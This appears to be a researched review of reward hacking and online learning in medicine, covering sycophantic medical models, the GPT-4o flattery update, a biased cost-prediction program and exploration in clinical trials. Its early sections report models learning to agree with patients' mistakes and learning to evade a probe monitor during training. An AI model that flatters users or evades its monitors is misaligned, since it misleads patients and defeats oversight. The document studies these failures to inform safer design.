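Wong and colleagues also built a medical version of the experiment, using questions patients had posted on a website and the doctors' replies. They added a leading question to each post. Half of the leading questions suggested a correct answer and half a plausible wrong one. For example, someone who asks which habits damage teeth might also suggest that smoking strengthens the gums.

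A judge gave the model 1 point for an answer consistent with the doctor's and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. This imitates a scorer that mostly rewards accuracy but also rewards pleasing answers. This deliberate flaw resembles a real one. Wong and colleagues list the flattery in a 2025 version of ChatGPT among recent examples of reward hacking.

The model learned to endorse patients' mistakes. It began to present the correct diagnosis as unlikely, or as secondary to the one the patient had suggested. It also used phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although the wording itself earned no reward. Some of its new behaviors did not involve agreeing with the patient, such as exaggerating how serious a problem was and recommending emergency care.

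Agreeing with the patient was initially a much better strategy for this model than ignoring the patient's suggestion. Wong and colleagues call agreement suboptimal because a correct answer earns twice as much, which is true for a model that knows the answer. But this model was initially right on only about a quarter of the training questions, so it would earn roughly 0.25 points per question if it ignored the suggestion. If it always agreed, it would earn 1 point when the patient was right and 0.5 when the patient was wrong, or 0.75 on average.

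Easier training questions might help because they reduce the advantage of always agreeing. By the same calculation, that advantage shrinks from about 0.50 points to 0.19 on a set where the model was initially right 56% of the time.

### Monitors during training

The researchers tried to stop the reward hacking with monitors that checked each answer for signs of it during training. One monitor was a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. The other was a judge model that reads the finished answer. An answer lost points whenever a monitor flagged it.

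At first, the probe did not reduce hacking and the judge reduced it only somewhat. Both had been set to avoid false alarms, and in tests on sample answers, the judge caught only 14% of the hacks and the probe 18%.

Wong and colleagues then made both monitors more sensitive and replaced the hardest training questions with easier ones. They also used a more capable model as the judge. They stopped penalising the answers that the probe flagged and left them out of training instead.

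| Improved monitor | Change in hacking, percentage points | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | −22.4 | −1.2 |
| Judge | −23.2 | None |

These changes are relative to the model trained without a monitor. Hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the half point for agreement, which implies that the half point had raised the hacking rate by about 23 percentage points. All of those extra answers contradicted the doctor's. The accuracy figures come from questions without a leading suggestion, so they measure what the model knows, not whether it keeps its answer when a question suggests a different one.

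The improved probe was still a poor detector. On sample answers, it caught 75% of the hacks but also flagged 48% of the other answers. That many false alarms would make it impractical in a hospital, but it can work in training, where leaving out a good answer does little harm because the model can write another.

Leaving out flagged answers also gives the model less opportunity to learn to evade the probe. In a programming task, Wong and colleagues found that models penalised by a probe first used hacks that the probe already missed. Later, the models' internal activity changed so that the probe no longer detected their hacks. When the researchers left out the flagged answers instead, the models' internal activity did not change in this way, although some models still used hacks that the probe already missed.

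A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work. In the same task, the researchers simulated monitors that made random errors. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model cannot exploit random errors, because they follow no pattern.

The success in the medical task may also be hard to repeat with an unknown flaw. The researchers told the judge that the scorer gives some credit for matching the patient's framing, which almost describes the loophole. They also used examples of hacking from this task to decide how sensitive the monitors should be. A developer who knew that much about a flaw could remove the half point for matching the framing instead.

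### Would these hacks reach patients?

The researchers found these hacks during training, in models responding to exam questions, published cases, search puzzles, old forum posts or simulated patients. None of these results measures harm to real patients. Lai and colleagues describe their model as a research prototype that nobody should use for medical advice.

Developers can fix the hacks they notice, so the hacks most likely to reach a released product are those that both the reward and the final tests miss. Testing with a different judge model only partly guards against this. In the programming task, models trained against one judge lowered its accuracy by 43% and that of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. The three independent judges in Hua and colleagues' evaluation may therefore share some of the training judge's weaknesses, which makes the human expert's scores more valuable.

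Judges may not agree on what reward hacking looks like. When Tarek and Beheshti asked two language models to rate 50 exam answers for signs of it, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −0.12 for answers from the model trained without penalties and zero for answers from the model trained with them.

Human checks can miss a flaw in the reward if they examine the wrong thing. In a blind check of 50 of the judge's verdicts in the medical chat experiment, people agreed with 96%. The judge was good at telling whether two medical answers matched, but the reward was flawed because it gave half a point for matching the patient. Reviewing only the highest-scoring answers could also have missed the problem, because an answer that endorsed a patient's mistake earned only half marks.

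## Have such failures been reported in real care?

Yes, but the best-documented failures involve a program that predicts costs and a general chatbot, not a system that chooses drug doses. A report counts as a case here if it meets four conditions:

1. Developers optimised a system for a score.
2. The system did well on that score.
3. The outcome they intended did not follow.
4. Somebody has documented the system's use in real care, or harm to a real person.

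The hacks that medical language models learned in training do not meet the fourth condition, and an inaccurate model does not meet the second. Drugs that improve a surrogate endpoint while harming patients do not meet the first, because nobody trained a system to choose them.

This test is broader than Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed definition of reward hacking, which also requires the system to do worse than the ordinary behaviour it replaced. Few reports from real care include that comparison.

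### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used program of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

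The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help. Doctors received information about those above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

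The developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and it did this well. Among patients scoring in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

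Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as needing less care than an equally ill White patient. More cost records would not correct this, because the program already predicted costs accurately.

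To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulated swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each program placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

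| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As in the glucose experiments, whether the original target was wrong depends on which reward is the true one. Health systems run these schemes partly to save money, but total cost is a poor target even for that purpose. The extra help works mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. The program trained on avoidable costs found more of the spending that the scheme could prevent, and it also selected more Black patients.

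The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the target with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This case meets all four conditions. The documented harm is unequal access to help, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure what happened to the patients who missed out. They also did not compare the program with how the hospital chose patients before it had the software, so we cannot tell whether the case meets the stricter definition of reward hacking. The program predicted costs, as its developers intended, and did not exploit a loophole they had overlooked.

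Even so, the case weakens the 2019 judgement by Challen and colleagues that these failures were "merely theoretical in medicine". At the time, hospitals were already using a program that met its target without serving its purpose. The judgement holds only if it excludes programs that make predictions but don't choose treatments.

### Shortcuts that researchers caught

A model can also score well by using a clue that has little to do with the illness, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues described an example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). In their data, about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A neural network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. It could therefore score well on combined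 data from the two systems by learning which one had more pneumonia, but this would be useless at a third hospital.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a different shortcut in a model for detecting collapsed lungs. The model's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and 0.77 when they did not. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so the model was better at finding patients who had already been diagnosed.

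The best-known example dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real in the records, because doctors often sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that relied on this prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

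The researchers found the asthma rule because that model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data was the most accurate model, but nobody could easily inspect it. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, since it might have learned the same rule and others they didn't know about.

None of these examples is a failure in real care, because the researchers caught the flaws before the models affected any patient's treatment. The X-ray shortcuts are also closer to a problem of biased data than to reward hacking. More varied images would weaken them, while more records of the same kind would strengthen the asthma rule.

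### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the weighted mix of reward signals OpenAI uses to train its models. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

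An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users rate them 0.6 and 0.9 on average. The honest answer has the higher weighted total as long as user ratings carry less than 40% of the weight, but training favours flattery when they carry more.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of these measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial was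 a weak check on the new reward because both depended on whether users were pleased.

By OpenAI's account, the update meets the first three conditions. It meets the fourth because it was released to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom ask about their health. It also comes closer than the cost program to reward hacking in the strict sense. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were a reasonable proxy, and it judged the new model worse than the one it replaced. Both are the company's judgements, not published measurements of the true reward.

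There is little evidence that this version harmed anyone's health. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a post by a Reddit user who had told ChatGPT about stopping their medication. By the user's account, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case, but acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health.

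Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These figures cover ChatGPT in general, and most of the conversations may not have involved the withdrawn version, which was available for less than a week.

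The figures also can't show how many of these crises the chatbot caused. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Many of them might have become ill without a chatbot, and others might have got worse because of it without any journalist hearing about them.

### What later lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits make more specific claims about medical harm. They remain allegations, and some clearly concern other versions of ChatGPT.

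Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* describes a man with schizoaffective disorder who claims that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions and led to repeated stays in hospital. The first was in September 2024, seven months before the update. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports another suit, over a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose. His parents allege that on 31 May 2025, a month after OpenAI withdrew the update, ChatGPT advised him to take a sedative for nausea caused by a herbal supplement.

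The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* reports on a man who says he repeatedly told GPT-4o about his diagnosis and medication in 2025. He alleges that it still endorsed his delusions during a manic episode, which ended in a suicide attempt. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and guide people towards real-world support. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* describes an October 2026 suit in which parents allege that the chatbot helped their daughter reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died.

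Eight US states sued OpenAI the same month. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) summarises their argument that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages users to trust it, which can lead to harmful medical advice. No court has established these claims.

If a court accepted one of the private claims, that would show that somebody was harmed, but the claim would count as a case here only if evidence also linked the harmful answer to the score the model was trained on. A chatbot can give dangerous advice because it is wrong about a drug, which is an ordinary error, or because agreeing with users earned it a higher reward in training, and the conversation alone may not show which.

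### Targets that people chose

Software can harm patients even when it does what its owners want. In January 2020, Practice Fusion, a US company that supplied doctors with software for patient records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice. The company admitted taking payments from an opioid manufacturer in return for letting it help design an alert about pain treatment, which appeared while doctors were seeing patients. Prosecutors said that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not.

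The alerts do not meet the third condition because prescriptions increased, as intended. They also fall outside Amodei and colleagues' list, which covers only accidents, because this was a crime. Better reward design would not have prevented it, since the people who chose the target wanted the wrong outcome.

Official targets can create milder versions of the problem. US hospitals report how often they follow SEP-1, a government measure for sepsis care that includes blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, each with a deadline. A hospital fails a case if it misses any required step. If each case required six steps and a hospital completed each step 90% of the time, only 53% of cases would pass. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) put average compliance at about 49% in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

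A hospital can raise its score on the sepsis measure by treating patients faster or by changing how it records their treatment. The deadlines depend on when sepsis began, and reviewers at three hospitals agreed on that time in only 36% of cases. If a hospital records a later start, antibiotics that were given late can count as on time. The measure also requires a fixed volume of fluid for some patients, which may harm those with weak hearts or lungs.

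Developers now offer AI tools that help hospitals meet the measure. In one project, five emergency departments combined automated monitoring with specialist nurses and remote consultations, and compliance rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. This may well have helped patients, since Nguyen and colleagues also cite a large study in which patients whose care met the measure were less likely to die within 30 days. But a system optimised for compliance could also raise its score through better paperwork or unnecessary fluids. This kind of reward hacking is plausible, but no case has been documented.

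AI note-taking software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, raises a similar question about billing. In the United States, payment for a visit depends partly on the complexity recorded in the note. Some health systems reported in 2025 that doctors recorded more diagnoses and billed for more work after adopting such software.

Higher bills could mean that doctors used to leave out work they had done, or that the new notes make visits look more complicated than they were. The totals don't show which is true, but independent reviewers could find out by comparing the notes with recordings of the same visits. A rise in billing also doesn't show that the software's developers optimised it for billing, or that the notes became less accurate as a result, and both would have to be true for this to count as a case.

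### A model that was simply inaccurate

By contrast, hospitals widely adopted the sepsis model made by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, before independent researchers found that it performed poorly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) gives its sensitivity as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would therefore identify 33, miss 67 and raise about 240 false alarms.

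Such a model can harm patients if staff rely on it or waste time on its alerts, but it fails the second condition because it usually missed the sepsis it was supposed to recognise. Comparing its alerts with patients' diagnoses was enough to show this. The cost program would have passed the same kind of check, because it predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients alike.

### Why a hacked reward might go unrecorded

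Challen and colleagues imagined a system that keeps learning while it treats patients and hacks its reward during one patient's care. None of these cases involves such a system. One reason is that few systems that keep learning during care have been used. Hadweh and colleagues report that computing demands, safety concerns and the difficulty of fitting reinforcement learning into hospital routines still limit its use at the bedside. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence about how often these systems would fail if hospitals used them widely.

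If such a failure did occur, incident databases and device reports might not reveal it. The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices, but someone first has to suspect the device. In the example of the heparin pulses, all four of the day's blood tests would be in range, so if the patient developed a clot, staff could easily blame the illness. Even if they suspected the program, they probably wouldn't know what reward its developers had used, so their report might describe only a wrong dose.

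A small increase in deaths is also hard to notice. Suppose 10% of patients with some condition normally die, and a flawed dosing program raises this to 11%. A hospital that treats 1,000 of these patients a year would see 110 deaths instead of 100, but chance alone typically moves the total by nine or ten. A trial would need nearly 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

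The two clearest cases came to light under unusual conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the cost program's inputs, its objective and data on the patients' later health, which companies usually keep private. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to users, who complained within days, and OpenAI then described the rewards it had used. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, even OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Patients on a drip, by contrast, cannot see that a program is timing their doses to a blood test. To find out, an investigator would need the reward formula, the time of every dose and test, and the patients' later outcomes.

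## What happens when an algorithm experiments on real patients?

Few learning algorithms have experimented on patients, and most of those chose text messages rather than drugs. A badly chosen message usually does the patient little harm, so these trials are a better guide to whether exploration helps than to how dangerous it can be. The way learning algorithms explore shows the danger more clearly.

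### Why a learner tries options it thinks are worse

An online learner gets results only for the treatments it chooses. Suppose drug A helps 50% of patients and drug B helps 70%, and a program tries each drug once, then always picks the one with the better record. There is a 15% chance that A works and B fails in those first two trials. The program will then give A to every later patient, because A's one success keeps its record above zero while B's stays at zero. Underrating a drug can therefore be a permanent error, whereas an overrated drug soon loses its good record because the program keeps giving it and records the failures.

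The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the program picks at random from all available actions. Otherwise, it picks the one that looks best so far. This gives drug B more chances, but when the program picks at random, it doesn't use what it has learned, so it is as likely to pick a dose that harmed every previous patient as one it has hardly tried.

The danger also depends on how often the program acts. With ε at 5%, a program that makes one decision a day picks at random about once every three weeks. An insulin controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would give about 14 random doses. Insulin acts for hours, so the effects of these doses can overlap.

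Thompson sampling explores more selectively. For each treatment, the program tracks which success rates are plausible given the results so far and draws one of them at random. It then gives the patient the treatment with the highest draw. The chance of choosing a treatment therefore equals the probability, on current evidence, that it is the best.

Suppose the program in the example above began by treating every success rate as equally plausible. After one success with A and one failure with B, the next patient would have a 1 in 6 chance of being given B. After five successes with A and five failures with B, that chance would fall to about 1 in 900.

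Even so, the program can learn that a treatment is harmful only by giving it to someone, and only if the harm lowers its reward. If a heparin program's reward depends on the aPTT alone, a bleed will not make it less likely to repeat the dose.

### How a randomised trial differs

Doctors also assign treatments by chance in randomised trials, but with several safeguards. Patients agree to take part after hearing about the treatments and their risks. Experts are uncertain which treatment is better, so nobody knowingly gives a patient worse care. An independent board usually reviews the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial early under rules the researchers wrote in advance. The ventilator trial of 2000, for instance, ended early because fewer patients were dying when the ventilator gave them small breaths.

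A patient could consent to a pump that tries different doses within a stated range. The condition of genuine uncertainty is harder to meet, because researchers designing a trial select a few treatments that experts consider reasonable, whereas an epsilon-greedy program picks from everything its software allows. Experts already know that a large dose of insulin won't help a patient whose glucose is low. A monitoring board could notice that patients as a group were doing badly, but it would be too slow to intervene in single doses, so the software would need limits on each dose from the start.

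Some trials come closer to online learning by changing a patient's odds of getting each treatment as results arrive. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace this idea to the 1930s, when Thompson sampling was first proposed for allocating patients. Machine learning researchers now use the method widely, but it remains rare in trials, partly because of what happened with a treatment for newborns in the 1980s.

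In 1985, researchers at the University of Michigan compared extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, with conventional care for newborns whose lungs were failing. They assigned treatments by a rule that works like drawing coloured balls from an urn, with one colour for each treatment. The ball drawn decides an infant's treatment and goes back in the urn, and the researchers then add a ball for whichever treatment the result favours.

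Twelve infants took part. One received conventional care and died, and the other eleven received ECMO and survived.

The rule can easily produce such a lopsided split. Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and then one infant survives on ECMO and another dies on conventional care. The urn now holds three balls for ECMO and one for conventional care. If every infant on ECMO survives, there is a 23% chance that the next ten infants will all receive it.

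It is hard to draw conclusions from a comparison group of one. If ECMO made no difference and one of the twelve infants was going to die either way, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the infant on conventional care. That infant might also have been sicker than the others.

As intended, the rule had kept all but one infant off the treatment that seemed worse. But the trial was heavily criticized, and doctors in Boston ran another. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of the 29 infants on ECMO survived, compared with six of the ten on conventional care. Four more infants had died on the treatment that the first trial had suggested was worse. A more balanced first trial might have made the second unnecessary, but it would have put more infants on conventional care.

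Accounts differ on how the Boston doctors allocated infants. Robertson and colleagues describe fixed randomisation, while *Pediatric ECMO Research* calls both trials adaptive. It adds that both caused controversy over how the researchers obtained consent.

The urn had favoured the right treatment. In a later review of four trials, 77% of infants survived to leave hospital with ECMO and 44% without it. But the doctors who wanted more evidence were being reasonable, because promising treatments often disappoint. *Ethics in extracorporeal life support* notes that only one of four randomised trials of ECMO in adults with respiratory failure found a clear advantage.

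Robertson and colleagues distinguish between the interests of patients in a trial and those of people who will later have the illness. Moving patients quickly to the treatment that looks better favours those in the trial but risks weaker evidence for future patients. The balance depends on the trial's design. Cancer researchers have used adaptive allocation in well-known trials such as I-SPY 2.

Adapting is also harder when outcomes arrive late. Much of the theory assumes that researchers know how each patient fared before they treat the next. A hospital that enrolled five patients a week and measured survival at 90 days would treat about 64 patients before it had a result for the first.

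### Trials in which algorithms chose messages

Text messages and phone notifications avoid many of these problems, because their effects on behaviour can appear within a day and a poor choice is rarely dangerous. Zhao (2026) observes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that researchers can randomise such messages rapidly, which would be unethical for high-risk treatments.

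HeartSteps, a phone and activity-tracker programme that encourages people to move more, is an example of a cautious start. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a HeartSteps trial in cardiac rehabilitation patients. Twice a day for about three months, the software sends an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.5. It explores by randomising, but it does not learn from the results during the trial. Each person contributes about 180 random decisions, and the researchers use the data to build a simulator and to set the starting assumptions of a learning algorithm for a later trial.

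*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics trial, in which an algorithm kept learning while it was in use. The researchers enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave them toothbrushes with sensors. The algorithm used a variant of Thompson sampling to decide, before each usual brushing time, whether to send a prompt. It made 140 decisions for each person over 70 days and updated its policy every Sunday using everyone's data. The researchers had first tried a pilot version on ten people, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024).

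An engineering error spoiled the data of seven participants, and the learning service failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two more in January 2024, affecting 24. Each morning the program planned prompts for the next 70 days so that a phone could keep following its last schedule if the service failed. If the program couldn't make a new schedule, it decided at random whether to send each prompt, with a probability of 0.5. These backups are sensible for toothbrushing prompts, but neither would be safe in an insulin pump. An old schedule would not account for the patient's current glucose, and random doses could harm the patient.

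Trella and colleagues also checked whether the patterns the program had learned could be due to chance. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference in that situation, and compared the results with the program's estimates from the actual trial. The comparison supported the estimates that evening prompts helped poor brushers who had received few prompts and had not opened the app, and that morning prompts did not help engaged people who already brushed well. But the program had also come to favour morning prompts for poor brushers who had already received several, and this pattern looked like chance.

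An online learning algorithm acts on such conclusions before anyone has checked them. Here the harm was limited to a few unnecessary notifications. Trella and colleagues left the main question, whether the programme improved people's brushing, to a separate analysis.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a benefit from the REINFORCE trial, which randomly assigned 60 people with type 2 diabetes to receive daily text messages or none. Each day, the algorithm chose a message's features, such as a positive tone or a mention of loved ones, and the software picked a matching text from 128 that the researchers had written. The algorithm could therefore explore only among approved texts. Its reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the patient took, as measured by electronic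 pill bottles.

Over six months, adherence averaged 74.3% with messages and 67.7% without. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). They can't say how much of the gain came from the algorithm's learning, because no group received ordinary, unpersonalised messages. The reward was also only a proxy for adherence, because a pill bottle records when someone opens it, not whether they swallow the pill. The paper does not discuss adverse events, so it is unclear whether messages about the consequences of missing doses upset anyone.

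*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which compared a learning algorithm with simpler ways of choosing messages. The 13,463 participants were Fitbit users who were relatively inactive members of the public, not patients. The algorithm, which was epsilon-greedy, chose one of six themes and one of two times for a daily notification. The table shows how many more steps a day the algorithm's group gained than each of the other groups.

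| Compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No notifications | 296 | 210 |
| Random notifications | 218 | 147 |
| Notifications based on an initial survey | 238 | 135 |

The main test was in the second month, when only the difference from no notifications was statistically significant. Even the group without notifications walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial. The analysis covered just 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled, because many withdrew, had too little data or turned out to be ineligible.

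It is unclear how often the program experimented on participants. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of a random choice, but they also write that a lower ε leads to more exploration, which contradicts that definition. This case supports Zhao's argument that researchers should report randomisation probabilities as part of the policy.

Using a learning algorithm to choose messages did not help overall in StayWell, a texting programme for depression and anxiety. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports that symptom scores fell by about a quarter on average, but people whose messages the algorithm chose did no better than those who received random messages or only a question about their mood. The algorithm seemed to help people with mild depression, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Without the comparison groups, they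 might have credited the algorithm with the whole improvement.

### Algorithms that set doses

The best-known trial of reinforcement learning for insulin had no comparison group. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a program called RL-DITR on the hospital records of 12,981 people. One part learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin. The other part practised choosing doses using these predicted responses, while also learning to stay close to the doses doctors had given.

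The researchers then used the program's advice to treat 16 hospital patients for up to five days. They don't mention updating the program during the trial, so its policy appears to have been fixed beforehand, with all its exploration done in simulation. A doctor reviewed the advice twice a day and could reject it. The doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. The fall doesn't show that the program did better than doctors, because Wang and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by the same 2.5 millimoles per litre. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia is weak evidence of safety, because even if one patient in six were to have a severe episode under the program, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none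 among 16.

Two newer trials did include a comparison group. UVA Health's *New Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* describes one in which 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. Time in a safe glucose range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% among those who got weekly advice from an algorithm, and from 50.2% to 55.3% among those who relied on checking their own glucose.

The other trial involved 300 hospital patients who needed oxygen. HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* (2026) reports that patients spent 85% of the time in the target range when a device adjusted the flow automatically, compared with 63% when staff adjusted it. Neither account mentions any dose chosen to learn from its effect. An algorithm can achieve such results by measuring the patient and correcting towards a target.

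Automated insulin pumps on the market also use glucose readings to adjust insulin towards a glucose target, and some change their own settings over days. The Omnipod 5, for example, updates its baseline rate when the user fits a new pod, based on recent insulin use. The iLet bases its first doses on the user's weight and then adapts them.

These pumps adapt, but they do not explore in the sense used here. They change the dose because the readings suggest that the patient needs more or less insulin, and any information this yields about the patient's response is a by-product. They therefore avoid the random doses of an epsilon-greedy controller. As with drug B, the drawback is that a pump that never tries an alternative may settle on acceptable settings when better ones exist.

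An algorithm can also adapt in harmful ways without exploring. Suppose someone often eats snacks without entering them into their insulin pump, and the pump gradually raises its baseline rate to compensate. On a day without snacks, the higher rate could push that person's glucose too low.

### Does refusing to explore cost lives?

Even if no algorithm experimented on patients, people with the same illness would still receive different treatments, depending on the hospital or the doctor's habits. Some would get the worse treatment, and doctors would often not learn which one it was, because hospital records rarely let them separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it. Advocates of more experimentation can therefore argue that avoiding it also harms patients.

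Suppose 10,000 people a year have some condition. Depending on their hospital, half receive a treatment under which 30% die, and half receive one under which 25% die. The worse treatment causes 250 extra deaths a year. A randomised trial would need about 2,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Half of them would receive the worse treatment, the same share as without the trial, so the trial should cause no extra deaths. If doctors then acted on the result, they would prevent 250 deaths every year.

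This argument is strong for randomising between treatments that doctors already use, but much weaker for letting a program try any dose its software allows. The calculation depends on patients facing the same risks in the trial as outside it, and a random dose that no doctor would give adds a new risk.

Also, not all the variation between doctors is arbitrary. For example, a program that randomised vasopressor doses could override a decision to give a dying patient comfort care only. Patients also expect a doctor to choose what seems best for them. A doctor who lets chance decide, partly to benefit future patients, needs the current patient's consent even if the average risk is the same.

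A conventional trial with a monitoring board could answer the question in this example without an online learner. A learner is more useful when there are many options to compare and the results arrive quickly, as with the themes and timing of daily messages. A program that chooses drug doses could meet most of the objections if patients gave consent, the program chose only between doses that doctors already consider reasonable for the patient, and doctors could overrule it. But it would then learn nothing about doses outside that range, even if one of them was better.

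## Which methods keep a learning algorithm from trying dangerous treatments?

Safe Bayesian optimisation lets a learning program go beyond the doses that doctors already consider reasonable by widening the permitted range as evidence accumulates.

### Widening the range of doses

The program starts with a few doses that doctors know to be safe for the patient. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict the effect of every other dose. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is small for doses close to ones the patient has already had and larger for unfamiliar ones. The program may try a dose only if a pessimistic version of the prediction is safe:

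predicted value − β × standard deviation ≥ safety limit

Here β is the number of standard deviations the program subtracts from its prediction before checking it against the safety limit, so a higher β makes the check stricter. Suppose β is 2 and doctors want a patient's glucose to stay at or above 70 mg/dL. An insulin dose with a predicted low of 95 and a standard deviation of 8 passes, because 95 − 16 = 79. A dose with a predicted low of 85 and a standard deviation of 10 fails, because 85 − 20 = 65.

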